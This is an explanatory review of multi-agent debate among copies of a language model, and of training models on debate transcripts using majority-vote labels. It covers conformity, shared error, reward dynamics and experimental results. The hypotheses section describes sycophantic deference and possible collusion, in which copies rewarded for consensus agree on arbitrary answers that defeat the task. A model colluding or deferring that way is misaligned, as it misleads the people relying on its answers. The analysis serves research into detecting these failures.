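# Conformity and premature agreement when language agents train on their own dialogues

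## How copies of a model debate and how the transcripts become training data

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a language model answer the same question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. A language model writes text by repeatedly drawing the next word at random from probabilities set by its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Debaters with the same weights are copies, and they differ only in their random draws and their prompts, which may assign them different roles. Researchers first used debate to get better answers out of finished models. They have since begun to train models on the transcripts, often without an answer key, in which case they treat the answer most copies settled on as correct.

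Such training is meant to produce a model whose copies correct each other. It could also produce conformity, where a copy switches to its peers' answer because they hold it, or premature agreement, where a group settles on an answer before resolving its disagreement on the merits. The details of the procedure matter because a transcript of copies improving their answers can look much like a transcript of copies conforming.

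### The debate procedure

The standard version comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They typically used three agents (an agent here is one running instance of the model) and two rounds. It goes like this:

1. Each agent receives the question on its own and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A script pastes the other agents' responses into each agent's prompt and asks the agent to use them as additional information and give an updated answer.
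3. The script repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds, each time with the latest responses.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Debate has many variants. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) summarises the other agents' responses before passing them on. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) finds three main ways of reaching a decision: a majority vote, a judge, or consensus. Tillmann uses "consensus" only when nobody disagrees, and notes that it is sometimes unclear whether other papers use the word this way or to mean a majority. In the training literature, it mostly means a majority.

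Copies of a model can disagree because one different word early in a chain of reasoning can lead to a different answer. This can happen even at the lowest randomness setting. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five instances of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions at that setting and disagreed on 1,048 of them.

There are two reasons to expect copies of a model to catch each other's mistakes. The first is that checking reasoning is often easier than producing it, so a copy may notice a mistake in another copy's work that it would have made itself. Yilun Du made roughly this case in MIT News' *Multi-AI collaboration helps reasoning and factual accuracy in large language models* (2023), describing models that improve their answers by scrutinising those of their counterparts. The second reason is statistical. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*,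 traces the appeal of debate to Condorcet's eighteenth-century argument that a majority of many voters, each somewhat better than chance, is far more reliable than any one of them. That argument requires voters to err independently, which copies with identical weights are unlikely to do.

Researchers saw signs of conformity from the start. Du and colleagues described their agents as "agreeable" and saw debates converge on wrong answers that the agents then confidently affirmed. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) read debates run with their original prompt and found agents discarding correct answers to copy a peer's wrong but confident one. With three agents built on a small Qwen model, this happened in at least one round of 28% of debates. They then wrote a stricter prompt that required an agent to add at least one new reasoning step when changing its answer,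 and went on to train on the debates.

### An example with three copies

Suppose the question is 7 + 8 − 3. Copy A correctly answers 12, but copies B and C both drop the last step and answer 15. The copies then read each other's work. Current models do not fail at sums like this, but the sum stands in for problems long enough that a dropped step is easy to miss.

If A changes its answer to match the others, the final answers are 15, 15 and 15, and if it keeps its answer, they are 12, 15 and 15. The group's answer is 15 in both cases, by a vote of three to zero or two to one.

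### Consensus labels and ground truth

Training on a transcript requires a way to identify which parts to encourage. The straightforward way is to compare answers with the ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the models, from an answer key or a calculator. Another way is to use a consensus label, which is the group's majority answer treated as correct. Subramaniam and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks when they build a dataset from majority answers.

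With ground truth, a response gets a reward of 1 if its answer equals the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A consensus label replaces the correct answer with the majority answer, so in the example the rewarded answer changes from 12 to 15. *TTRL* (2025) applies the consensus rule to votes among separate attempts at a question, without any debate.

Consensus labels are attractive because they require no human effort and are right whenever the majority is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways in which these labels go wrong. The model's most common answer may be correct but lose the vote in a small, unlucky set of samples, or the most common answer may itself be wrong. Drawing more samples makes a wrong majority less likely in the first case and more likely in the second. For example,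 if a question has only two candidate answers and the model is right 60% of the time, three independent samples yield a wrong majority about 35% of the time, and 101 samples about 2%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the figures are about 65% and 98%. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that is decisively wrong produces votes that look highly reliable, and that one generally cannot detect the error without outside information.

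So the label 15 in the example could have come from a model that usually gets 12, if B and C were unlucky, or from one that usually gets 15, if A was lucky.

### Three ways of training on a transcript

Du suggested using debates as training data in the same MIT News article. Researchers now do it in three main ways.

The simplest training method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make the texts it ought to produce more probable, word by word. In their single-model version, Subramaniam and colleagues train on the responses whose answer matches the final majority. In the full version, they also train separate "critic" models on sequences of responses across the rounds. Some of these sequences begin with a different answer and end with the majority's. The paper counts these as successful corrections, and by that standard A's move from 12 to 15 would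 be one.

Preference learning uses pairs of texts, one preferred and one not. The usual method is *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, which needs no separate reinforcement-learning stage. For each text in a pair, DPO takes the ratio of the probability that the current model assigns to the probability that a frozen reference model assigns. Training then raises this ratio for the preferred text relative to the other. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues run debates among three copies of a model and pair responses that end on the majority answer, which are preferred, with responses that dissent. Training therefore uses the dissenting responses as examples of what to avoid, while imitation leaves them out.

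In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses during training and receives a reward for each. Papers in this literature repeatedly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that GRPO scores a response only by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four responses, and three match the label and receive a reward of 1, while the fourth receives 0. The average reward is 0.75, so the three matching responses score +0.25 each and become more probable, while the fourth scores −0.75 and becomes less probable. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change the signs.) If all four match, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

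With GRPO, the debate may contribute little more than the label. Srivastava and colleagues give a response 2 points for matching the debate's consensus answer, half a point for correct formatting and up to half a point for brevity. The reward does not depend on whether the agents were persuaded by arguments or simply gave in. Samanta and colleagues, who try all three methods, acknowledge that training on consensus may amplify biases already present in the model's output.

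### Four outcomes of a debate

Accuracy after a debate is a poor measure of what happened in it. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) sorts debates into four outcomes, based on whether the majority was right at the start and whether it was right at the end. The counts below come from the paper's worked example, in which three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 multiple-choice questions.

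| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Initial majority right** | Preserved: 146 | Debate collapse: 6 |
| **Initial majority wrong** | Correction: 5 | Unrepaired: 43 |

Debate changed the correctness of eleven group answers, but accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5% because the five corrections nearly cancelled the six debate collapses. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many answers changed. The change in accuracy always equals the number of corrections minus the number of debate collapses, divided by the number of questions. In this case, it is (5 − 6)/200, a drop of half a percentage point.

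This matters for training because very different changes in a model can leave its accuracy almost unchanged. If the copies had never revised their answers, the group would have scored 76.0%, slightly better than it did, but without making any corrections. A model that had learned to follow its peers more readily might show more collapses and more corrections, also with little net effect on accuracy.

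Both endings of the 12-and-15 example count as unrepaired in the table because the majority is wrong at the start and at the end. Seeing whether A gave in requires tracking each copy's answers as well as the group's. If A had persuaded B, the debate would have been a correction. If A and B had both started at 12 and then followed C to 15, it would have been a debate collapse.

### Three hypotheses and how to tell them apart

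If training on debates makes copies agree more, the favorable explanation is that they have become better at finding and accepting sound arguments. There are three less favorable explanations, which can all be true at once.

Under the deference hypothesis, training teaches a copy to switch its answer because its peers disagree with it. This is close to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person or agent it is talking to at the expense of accuracy. A's own explanation can't show whether it deferred, since A can write a fluent account of its "mistake" whether it did or not. Varying what A sees is more informative. Hao and colleagues recorded each agent's initial answer and asked again under three conditions: with no peers, with the peers' answers only, and with the peers' answers and reasoning. About 37% of answers changed with no peers at all, so a raw count of switches greatly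 overstates peer influence. Of the answers that were stable without peers, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw only the peers' answers.

The 29.3% figure does not by itself measure harm, because if copies are usually right, an agent has reason to reconsider when two of them disagree with it, even if they give no argument. Of the 960 switches behind the figure, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Showing the agent random labels is a sharper test, because they carry no information. Shu did this with a panel of seven models judging whether computer code was correct, and 89.5% of the switches that followed went with the majority of the labels, which persuasion by evidence cannot explain. The panel mixed models from seven providers, so the method can be used to study copies, but the result does not give a rate for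 them.

The timing of answer changes offers a further, weaker clue. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made copies answer just after reading their peers, before they had written any reasoning. With one Qwen model, 65.4% of the copies that would go on to change their answer already gave the new one, compared with 22.3% when copies reconsidered alone. This could be capitulation, but a copy can also take in a good argument while reading it, and the same experiments found that peers' reasoning moved answers more than their bare conclusions did.

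According to the shared-error hypothesis, copies share an error before the debate begins. B and C both wrote 15 without having seen each other's work. If training on the label 15 makes every copy more likely to write 15 unprompted, the group will agree more without any copy deferring to another. Testing this requires measuring the answers that copies give alone. For example, the model could be given the sum a hundred times with no peers, before and after training. The answer 12 would become more common if training had spread sound arguments, and 15 would if it had spread the error. Over many questions, the relevant measure is error correlation, the degree to which agents give the same wrong answers. In the extreme case, called answer collapse, a trained model concentrates on one answer whether or not it is right. Model collapse is a broader decay in which models trained repeatedly on model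 output lose rare content and then quality. Errors can also become shared during the exchange itself, so solo answers need to be examined separately. Batra and colleagues found that unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more frequent after debate than after solitary reflection.

Collusion means that agents coordinate to serve their own rewards and defeat the purpose of their task. Copies rewarded for matching the group could score well by agreeing on anything, such as the first option listed or the longest response. Their opportunity to collude depends on how the labels are produced. Samanta and colleagues fix the labels before each round of training, so a response cannot change the label used to score it. In a repeated loop, however, the updated copies produce the next set of labels.

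Suppose all three copies reliably answer 12 when asked alone but 15 when they debate. Deference would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not establish collusion. A further test is whether the agreement fades when training continues with a reward for matching the ground truth instead of reaching consensus. Another is to paraphrase the messages or replace one copy with an unrelated model. Either change should disrupt a convention that only the copies share, whereas the point that B and C forgot to subtract 3 survives rewording and should persuade any competent reader.

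## What mathematical models predict about agreement among copies

Deference and shared error can both lead copies to unanimity, but through different steps, which mathematical models can represent separately. The models below mostly ignore what the copies write and track only their answers, which makes the models crude but their assumptions easy to inspect.

### Debate as belief updating

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents a copy's belief about a question as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. If the counts are 3 for "12" and 2 for "15", the copy answers "12" with probability 3/5. (Formally, the copy draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities, and then draws its answer using that set. On average, an answer's probability is its share of the counts.) After each round, a copy adds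 1 to an answer's count for every copy that gave that answer, including itself. Each peer's answer is therefore treated as equally strong evidence, regardless of the argument behind it.

Suppose three copies all start with these counts, 12 is correct, and every copy reads every other. One round can go four ways:

| Copies answering 12 | Chance | New counts for 12 and 15 | New belief in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
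| 3 | 21.6% | 6 and 2 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 and 3 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 and 4 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 and 5 | 0.375 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6, the same as the copies' starting belief. This is because copies that believe in 12 to degree 0.6 will on average cast 60% of their votes for it, and adding votes in that proportion leaves the proportion unchanged. Choi and colleagues prove this for any number of copies and answers. The belief is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value.

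A single debate can still go well or badly. Early votes matter most, because each later vote is a smaller share of the total. The process closely resembles Pólya's urn, in which one repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same color. The share of each color eventually settles somewhere between 0 and 1, at a level that depends on the luck of the first draws. The copies in this model therefore keep disagreeing at a steady rate. Real debates often end in unanimity, so the model leaves out something that pulls copies together.

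The group's answer can also change even when the average belief does not. In the example, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time before the debate and 64.2% after one round. The debate makes the copies' shared belief more variable, and when a majority is already more likely to be right than wrong, a shift toward the wrong answer lowers its accuracy more than an equally large shift toward the right answer raises it.

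The theorem assumes mean-consistency, which means that the average belief of the copies an agent reads, itself included, equals the agent's own belief. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition because they always add the same counts. It can fail when copies read only some of their peers. Choi and colleagues describe three copies in a line, where the middle one reads both ends and each end reads only the middle. All start with a belief of 1/2 in the right answer, based on a total count of 2. If only the copy at one end then answers correctly, its belief stays at 1/2, the middle copy's falls to 2/5 and the far copy's to 1/4. The average of these is 0.383, slightly below the middle copy's 2/5, so the middle copy's belief is expected to fall a little further in the next round.

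Without mean-consistency, a copy's expected belief moves toward the average of the beliefs it reads, so copies that are better informed than their peers get worse and less informed ones get better. The pooled belief of a mixed group can still remain a martingale if everyone reads everyone and all agents start with equal total counts.

Choi and colleagues tested the prediction of no drift by tracking the average accuracy of five copies over five rounds on seven benchmarks. They describe the curves as essentially flat, but only some are. With a small Qwen model, accuracy on medical questions stayed within 0.2 points of 80.2%, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, the copies averaged 54.0% in the first round of debate, although the same model answering alone had averaged 81.4%. Answers that ran into the experiment's 512-token limit may account for part of that gap,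 but it is hard to reconcile with a process that has no drift. A more direct test fit the prediction better. The researchers replayed the next round of formal-logic debates five times, and the average accuracy of the replays stayed within 2.3 points of the accuracy before them. The assumption of no drift seems fairly accurate for some tasks but not for others.

### Private critique and drift

A copy that reads an argument can also check it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this step to the model. After each round, a copy adds its peers' answers to its counts as before, and also adds some counts of its own, based on its private critique of what it has read. Under mean-consistency, the expected belief in the right answer becomes:

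E[p_t] = p_(t−1) + δ / (S + C)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- p_(t−1) is the copy's belief in the right answer after the previous round, and E[p_t] is its expected belief after the next one.
- S is the total of the copy's counts so far. A copy with more accumulated evidence moves less.
- C is the total that one round adds. It equals m + w·n, where m is the weight of the copy's critique, n is the number of answers it reads, and w is the weight it gives to each.
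- δ is the advantage of the critique. It is the weight that the critique is expected to put on the right answer, minus m·p_(t−1), the weight it would put there by merely repeating the copy's present belief.

The copy in the earlier example has a belief of 0.6 and S = 5. It reads three answers with a weight of 1 each, and its critique also has a weight of 1, so C = 4. If the critique puts 0.8 on the right answer on average, then δ = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the expected belief rises to 0.6 + 0.2/9, or about 0.622. If that average is 0.4, then δ = −0.2, and the expected belief falls to about 0.578. If δ = 0, the expected belief stays at 0.6, and the belief is a martingale again.

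Liu and colleagues train models to make δ positive, but the formula also holds when δ is negative. A negative δ would describe harmful learned deference, in which a copy's own review of a debate tends to move it away from the right answer. This could happen, for example, if training has taught the copy to treat disagreement as proof that it made a mistake.

A copy could also defer by giving its peers' answers more weight, which corresponds to a larger w. Under mean-consistency, this does not change the direction of the expected belief. It makes each debate depend more on chance but leaves average accuracy unchanged.

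The sign of δ can also differ from question to question. Suppose a copy's "critique" just endorses whatever the majority of three copies said. A majority gives the more likely answer more often than a single copy does, so δ is positive (0.048 times m) when each copy is right with probability 0.6, and negative by the same amount when that probability is 0.4. Following the majority therefore helps on questions the copies mostly get right and hurts on questions they mostly get wrong, and it will look like an improvement on a benchmark with more questions of the first kind.

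Two of Choi and colleagues' experiments fit this account. In one, copies that agreed with the majority kept their answers. In the other, every copy adopted the majority's answer with 30% probability. After five rounds, average accuracy was 75.2% and 75.8% under these rules, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate. A plain vote without debate scored 76.9%. Accuracy reached 82.9% when correct answers were locked in using the answer key, so debates produced some right answers that were lost under the majority rules.

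Even a good critique has diminishing returns. Each round adds C to the copy's total counts, so the same δ moves the belief less and less. If δ stayed at 0.2 in the example, ten rounds would add 9.5 percentage points, of which 2.2 would come from the first round and 0.4 from the tenth. Liu and colleagues show that if δ never drops below some positive value μ, then the gain after T rounds is at least

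(μ/C) · log[(S_0 + (T + 1)C) / (S_0 + C)],

where S_0 is the starting total. This is a floor, but a ceiling of the same logarithmic form follows from the fact that δ cannot exceed m. The logarithm applies to losses as well, so a copy that had learned to defer would do most of its damage in the first few rounds.

The theory's weak point is that nobody observes δ. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure directly, and instead have a language model grade written critiques. The grades are reasonable evidence of the critiques' quality, but a copy may write a good critique and still follow the majority.

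### The effective number of voters

Identical weights make the same questions hard for every copy, so the copies' successes and failures correlate even when none influences another. A short calculation gives the cost to a vote. Score each of N copies 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If each is right with probability p, a single score has a variance of p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between any two copies' scores. The variance of the total is then N·p(1 − p) for the copies taken singly, plus N(N − 1)·ρ·p(1 − p) for the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of copies that are right, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also derives it:

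p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For n independent voters, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would be equally steady:

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

| Correlation ρ | Effective voters among 5 copies | Among 100 copies | Upper limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

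*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the formula to panels of language models that act as judges, and notes that the denominator is the standard "design effect" from statistics. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case in which three language-model trading signals had a correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, essentially no better than a single signal, while independent signals of the same quality would have reached 64.9%.

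The effective number measures how steady a vote is, and only indirectly how accurate it is. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that a large enough vote overcomes the correlation between copies if shared causes make them less reliable on some questions but still right more often than wrong. Adding copies cannot correct the vote on questions where shared causes push their accuracy below one half.

Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. A single copy scores 76%, and ρ is about 0.43. A majority vote among five copies scores 80.5%, and a vote among a million scores 80.0%, because it gets every harder question wrong.

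Liu and colleagues use the formula to explain why debates often improve for a round or two and then get worse. As copies read the same messages, ρ rises and the vote loses value, while the gains from critique shrink each round. The explanation is plausible, though a negative δ in later rounds would produce the same pattern.

Training can also raise ρ. If training made every copy in the last example always give its favorite answer, a single copy would score 80%, about as much as the vote did before. But ρ would then be 1, so a vote among five copies would be no more accurate than a single copy. With no disagreement left, later copies couldn't use it to find the errors on the remaining 20% of questions.

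### What rewarding the majority answer does

Rewarding the majority answer pushes copies toward agreement, even if none of them reads another's work. Suppose the reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for every other. Training usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model. This penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The goal is to find the answer probabilities that maximize the expected reward minus the penalty.

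At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. For that to hold, the quantity

reward − β · log(new probability / reference probability)

has to be the same for every answer. The majority answer has a reward that is larger by 1, so the logarithm of its ratio must be larger by 1/β. In other words, its probability grows by a factor of exp(1/β) relative to every other answer's, and so do its odds, p/(1 − p). The correct answer does not appear anywhere in the calculation.

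For example, a model might give a particular wrong answer to a question with probability 0.45, the right answer with probability 0.40 and other answers with probability 0.15. If β is 1, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.72. The updated model becomes the new reference after each round. The wrong answer starts with odds of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, and one update raises them to 2.22, a probability of 0.69.

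| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| After 1 update | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| After 2 updates | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| After 3 updates | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Three updates have turned a five-point lead into near-certainty. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves that repeating such updates from each new policy converges on a single answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the same rule and extend the analysis to other rewards that a model generates from its own output. They conclude that these rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences, which helps when its confidence correlates with correctness and hurts otherwise. If the right answer had started at 0.45, the same three updates would have raised it to 0.94.

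The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. They are based on the assumptions that every round of training reaches the exact optimum, that the vote always picks the more common answer, and that learning about one question does not affect any other.

They also depend on resetting the reference. If the original model remains the reference throughout, the wrong answer's probability stops rising at 0.69 however many rounds follow, because the penalty is always measured from that model. A smaller β weakens this protection. At β = 0.1, a fixed reference allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 22,000, and the wrong answer's probability can reach 0.9999. Some training runs omit the penalty, as Liu and colleagues did when they trained on ground truth.

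The assumption that the vote always picks the leading answer matters most when two answers are close. With eight samples, the right answer in the example would outnumber the wrong one about 36% of the time. One such vote would raise the right answer's probability to 0.64 and cut the wrong answer's to 0.27. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) model this sampling noise. The noise decides early in training which answer wins, and the reward then keeps widening that answer's lead. In the simplest version of their theory, the runner-up wins if a normally distributed noise term exceeds its initial deficit. Smaller training steps reduce the noise, which makes the initial leader more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong.

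In a real network, answers also share weights. Lowering the probability of an unpopular answer can therefore lower that of one of the two leading answers, and Hwang and colleagues show that this can make the runner-up win even without noise. Their calculations of these effects, made before training, predicted the eventual winners well in three language models on multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. So the initial percentages don't determine which answer wins when the top two are close, but the label still gives the correct answer no particular advantage.

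Debate among the copies can change the majority answer, which serves as the label when the reward is assigned. By the same arithmetic, training then strengthens the right answer if debate has corrected a wrong majority, but entrenches the mistake if debate has turned a right majority wrong.

### A tipping point for biased consensus

The belief-updating model had no force that would bring copies to unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, borrows one from the physics of magnets, where neighboring atoms tend to align. Agents choose between two options, scored +1 and −1, and b is the average score in a round. A 50–50 split gives b = 0, and unanimity gives +1 or −1. Apart from random fluctuations, the average in the next round is

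b_t = tanh[(λ·z·b_(t−1) + h) / T],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. The strength of conformity is λ, the number of peers that each agent sees is z, and the randomness of the agents' choices is T, which Okawa identifies with the sampling temperature. The term h is the pull that an agent feels without any peers. It combines a preference for the correct option with any bias.

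When b is small and h is zero, the formula multiplies b by roughly λz/T in each round. A chance imbalance fades if that number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. At λz/T = 2, a 55–45 split becomes about 60–40, then 69–31, 82–18 and 93–7. The abrupt change at 1 is a phase transition, and above it even a faint bias can decide which option the whole group adopts. The transition is sharp only in very large groups, because random fluctuations make it gradual in groups of the usual size.

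Okawa tested this on tasks without a correct answer, so that any consistent preference counted as bias. Groups of eleven agents chose between two arbitrary symbols, or decided whether Jane or John should get a given job. Okawa varied the temperature and raised the probability of one option. At low temperatures, a slight increase in that probability brought the group close to unanimity, often within a few rounds. High temperatures suppressed the effect, and letting agents see fewer peers weakened it. Mixed groups of GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek models reached weaker consensus than groups of copies, roughly as Okawa had predicted from parameters fitted to the copies alone.

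The temperature results are not conclusive evidence of conformity, because T divides h as well as λ in the formula. Lowering the temperature therefore makes agents with a common bias agree more even if λ is zero. With h = 0.1, agents that ignore each other split 55–45 at T = 1 and 88–12 at T = 0.1. Okawa's estimates of λ, based on how groups moved between rounds, were strongly positive for DeepSeek, positive for Llama and negative for the GPT models. A negative λ implies that peers' answers, if anything, pushed agents away, so the GPT models' agreement must have come from something else.

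Other researchers have tried to separate the two causes, with conflicting results. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies on a grid where each saw four neighbors, and estimated conformity and individual bias separately. Bias dominated in the models tested, and the groups showed gradual crossovers without a true phase transition, which favors the shared-error hypothesis. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fits a similar formula to nine language models and about 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most of the models fell in or near a region where a group can hold on to an established opinion even though each member would prefer the opposite if asked alone, which shared bias cannot explain.

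The two results are compatible if conformity differs between models and with the number of peers an agent can see. They concern opinions and arbitrary choices, whereas on a factual question h would include a pull toward the truth. These experiments don't provide an estimate of that pull.

None of these groups had trained on its own debates, but the formula suggests that such training could push copies past the tipping point in two ways. Rewarding agreement might raise λ by teaching each copy to defer to its peers. Rewarding the majority answer might instead make each copy's choices less random, which would act like a lower T. Sampling at a higher temperature could reverse much of the second effect, but a copy that had learned to defer would still follow its peers once they agreed.

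## Experiments on debates among copies that have not been trained on them

Training on debates can strengthen right answers or entrench mistakes, depending on what the transcripts contain. In most of the models tested without such training, debate both corrected wrong majorities and overturned right ones, but in very different proportions. Researchers disagree about whether copies gain more from reading each other's work or from rereading their own.

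### Right answers lost in debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate among three agents. The questions came from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions from 57 fields) and GSM8K (school math problems). The debate prompt followed Du and colleagues' original. Some groups mixed different models. The results for groups of copies, averaged over five runs of 100 questions, were:

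| Accuracy before → after debate (%) | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Debate barely affected GPT-4o-mini and lowered Llama's score on every test. Most of the changes were small compared with the uncertainty in the averages. The clearest exception was Mistral's drop on MMLU, to about the score expected from guessing among four options. A score that low suggests that garbled answers may have contributed to the drop, as well as bad arguments.

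Across all the groups, agents changed from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. An agent with a right answer was most likely to abandon it when no other agent shared it. Conformity would produce this pattern, but so would question difficulty, because an agent tends to be alone with a right answer on hard questions, where it might have changed its mind anyway. No agents in this experiment reconsidered their answers without peers, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

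Wynn and colleagues also tried to make agents prioritize accuracy, with a prompt that promised a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other and told them to maximize it. Agents did not switch from right to wrong answers significantly less often, and in many cases they switched more often. Perhaps they were already trying to be accurate but took their peers' agreement as evidence of correctness, in which case they would switch under either prompt. Training may also have given the models a habit of agreeing that the new prompt could not undo.

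Instructing debaters to behave differently also had little effect in a second study. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who puts agreement above accuracy. They tested every combination in five-round debates between two agents. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 83.62% on CommonsenseQA without personas and 81.98%, the lowest score, when both were peacemakers. The best combination scored 83.87%, so making the copies more independent raised accuracy by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

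Yao and colleagues also report a "disagreement collapse rate". This is the share of debates that do not end with every agent on the right answer, counting only debates in which the agents disagree at the start and at least one is right.

| Disagreement collapse rate (%) | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 62.7 | 81.7 |
| Two copies of Llama-3.3-70B | 62.1 | 86.4 |
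| Three copies of Qwen3-32B | 31.7 | 43.4 |
| Three copies of Llama-3.3-70B | 36.6 | 49.4 |

These rates are much higher than the rates of debate collapse in other studies because they exclude questions on which the copies agreed from the start and include every debate that ends without unanimous agreement on the right answer. A debate that ends two to one for the right answer therefore counts as a failure, although a majority vote would get it right. The pair of Llama copies had a rate of 86.4% but scored only 1.3 points lower on CommonsenseQA than a single copy. Two copies have no majority to settle a dispute, which probably explains part of the difference between pairs and trios.

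To find out whether agents gave up right answers through sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how far each agent echoed its peers instead of reasoning independently. On CommonsenseQA, the ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with how often agents abandoned a right answer during a disagreement. But the researchers had instructed the grader to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, so the two measures partly capture the same behavior.

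### Debate compared with revising alone

A copy that gets a second look at a question may improve without any help from its peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested for this with groups of ten copies. Each copy answered once alone and then revised its answer twice, under one of three conditions:

- In debate, it saw the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of its nine peers.
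- In self-correction, it got the same request to reconsider but saw only its own previous answer.
- In the noise condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems.

The tests were GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of five difficult MMLU subjects. Self-correction beat debate for all three models on both tests, although the differences for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. On MMLU-Hard, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% after self-correction, 65.0% after noise and 60.7% after debate. Debate also used nearly three times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as self-correction. On GSM-Hard, noise scored highest, at 63.2% compared with 58.8% for debate, so relevant reasoning helped these copies less than irrelevant reasoning did.

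The paper reports that agents adopted the most common peer answer up to 85.5% of the time. This measure appears to count every agent whose answer matches the most common one among its peers, including agents that had held that answer all along and so did not give in to their peers. In the experiment that produced the figure, an average of 87.2% of a group's copies already gave the same answer before reading anything. In the noise condition, where the "peer" answers belonged to other questions, the measure was 25.4%, close to the 25% expected by chance with four options.

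Comparing agreement across conditions gives a better idea of what peers do. After the last round, an average of 90.1% of the copies gave the group's most common answer if they had debated, and 81.7% if they had worked alone. This extra agreement is costly even when it does the individual copies no harm, as the accuracy of the average copy and of the group's vote shows:

| Accuracy (%) | Average copy, debate | Average copy, alone | Group vote, debate | Group vote, alone |
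|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 56.1 | 54.0 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 59.9 | 62.2 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 36.9 | 32.2 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 43.8 | 42.4 | 45.0 | 47.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 14.4 | 37.3 | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 59.0 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 65.3 |

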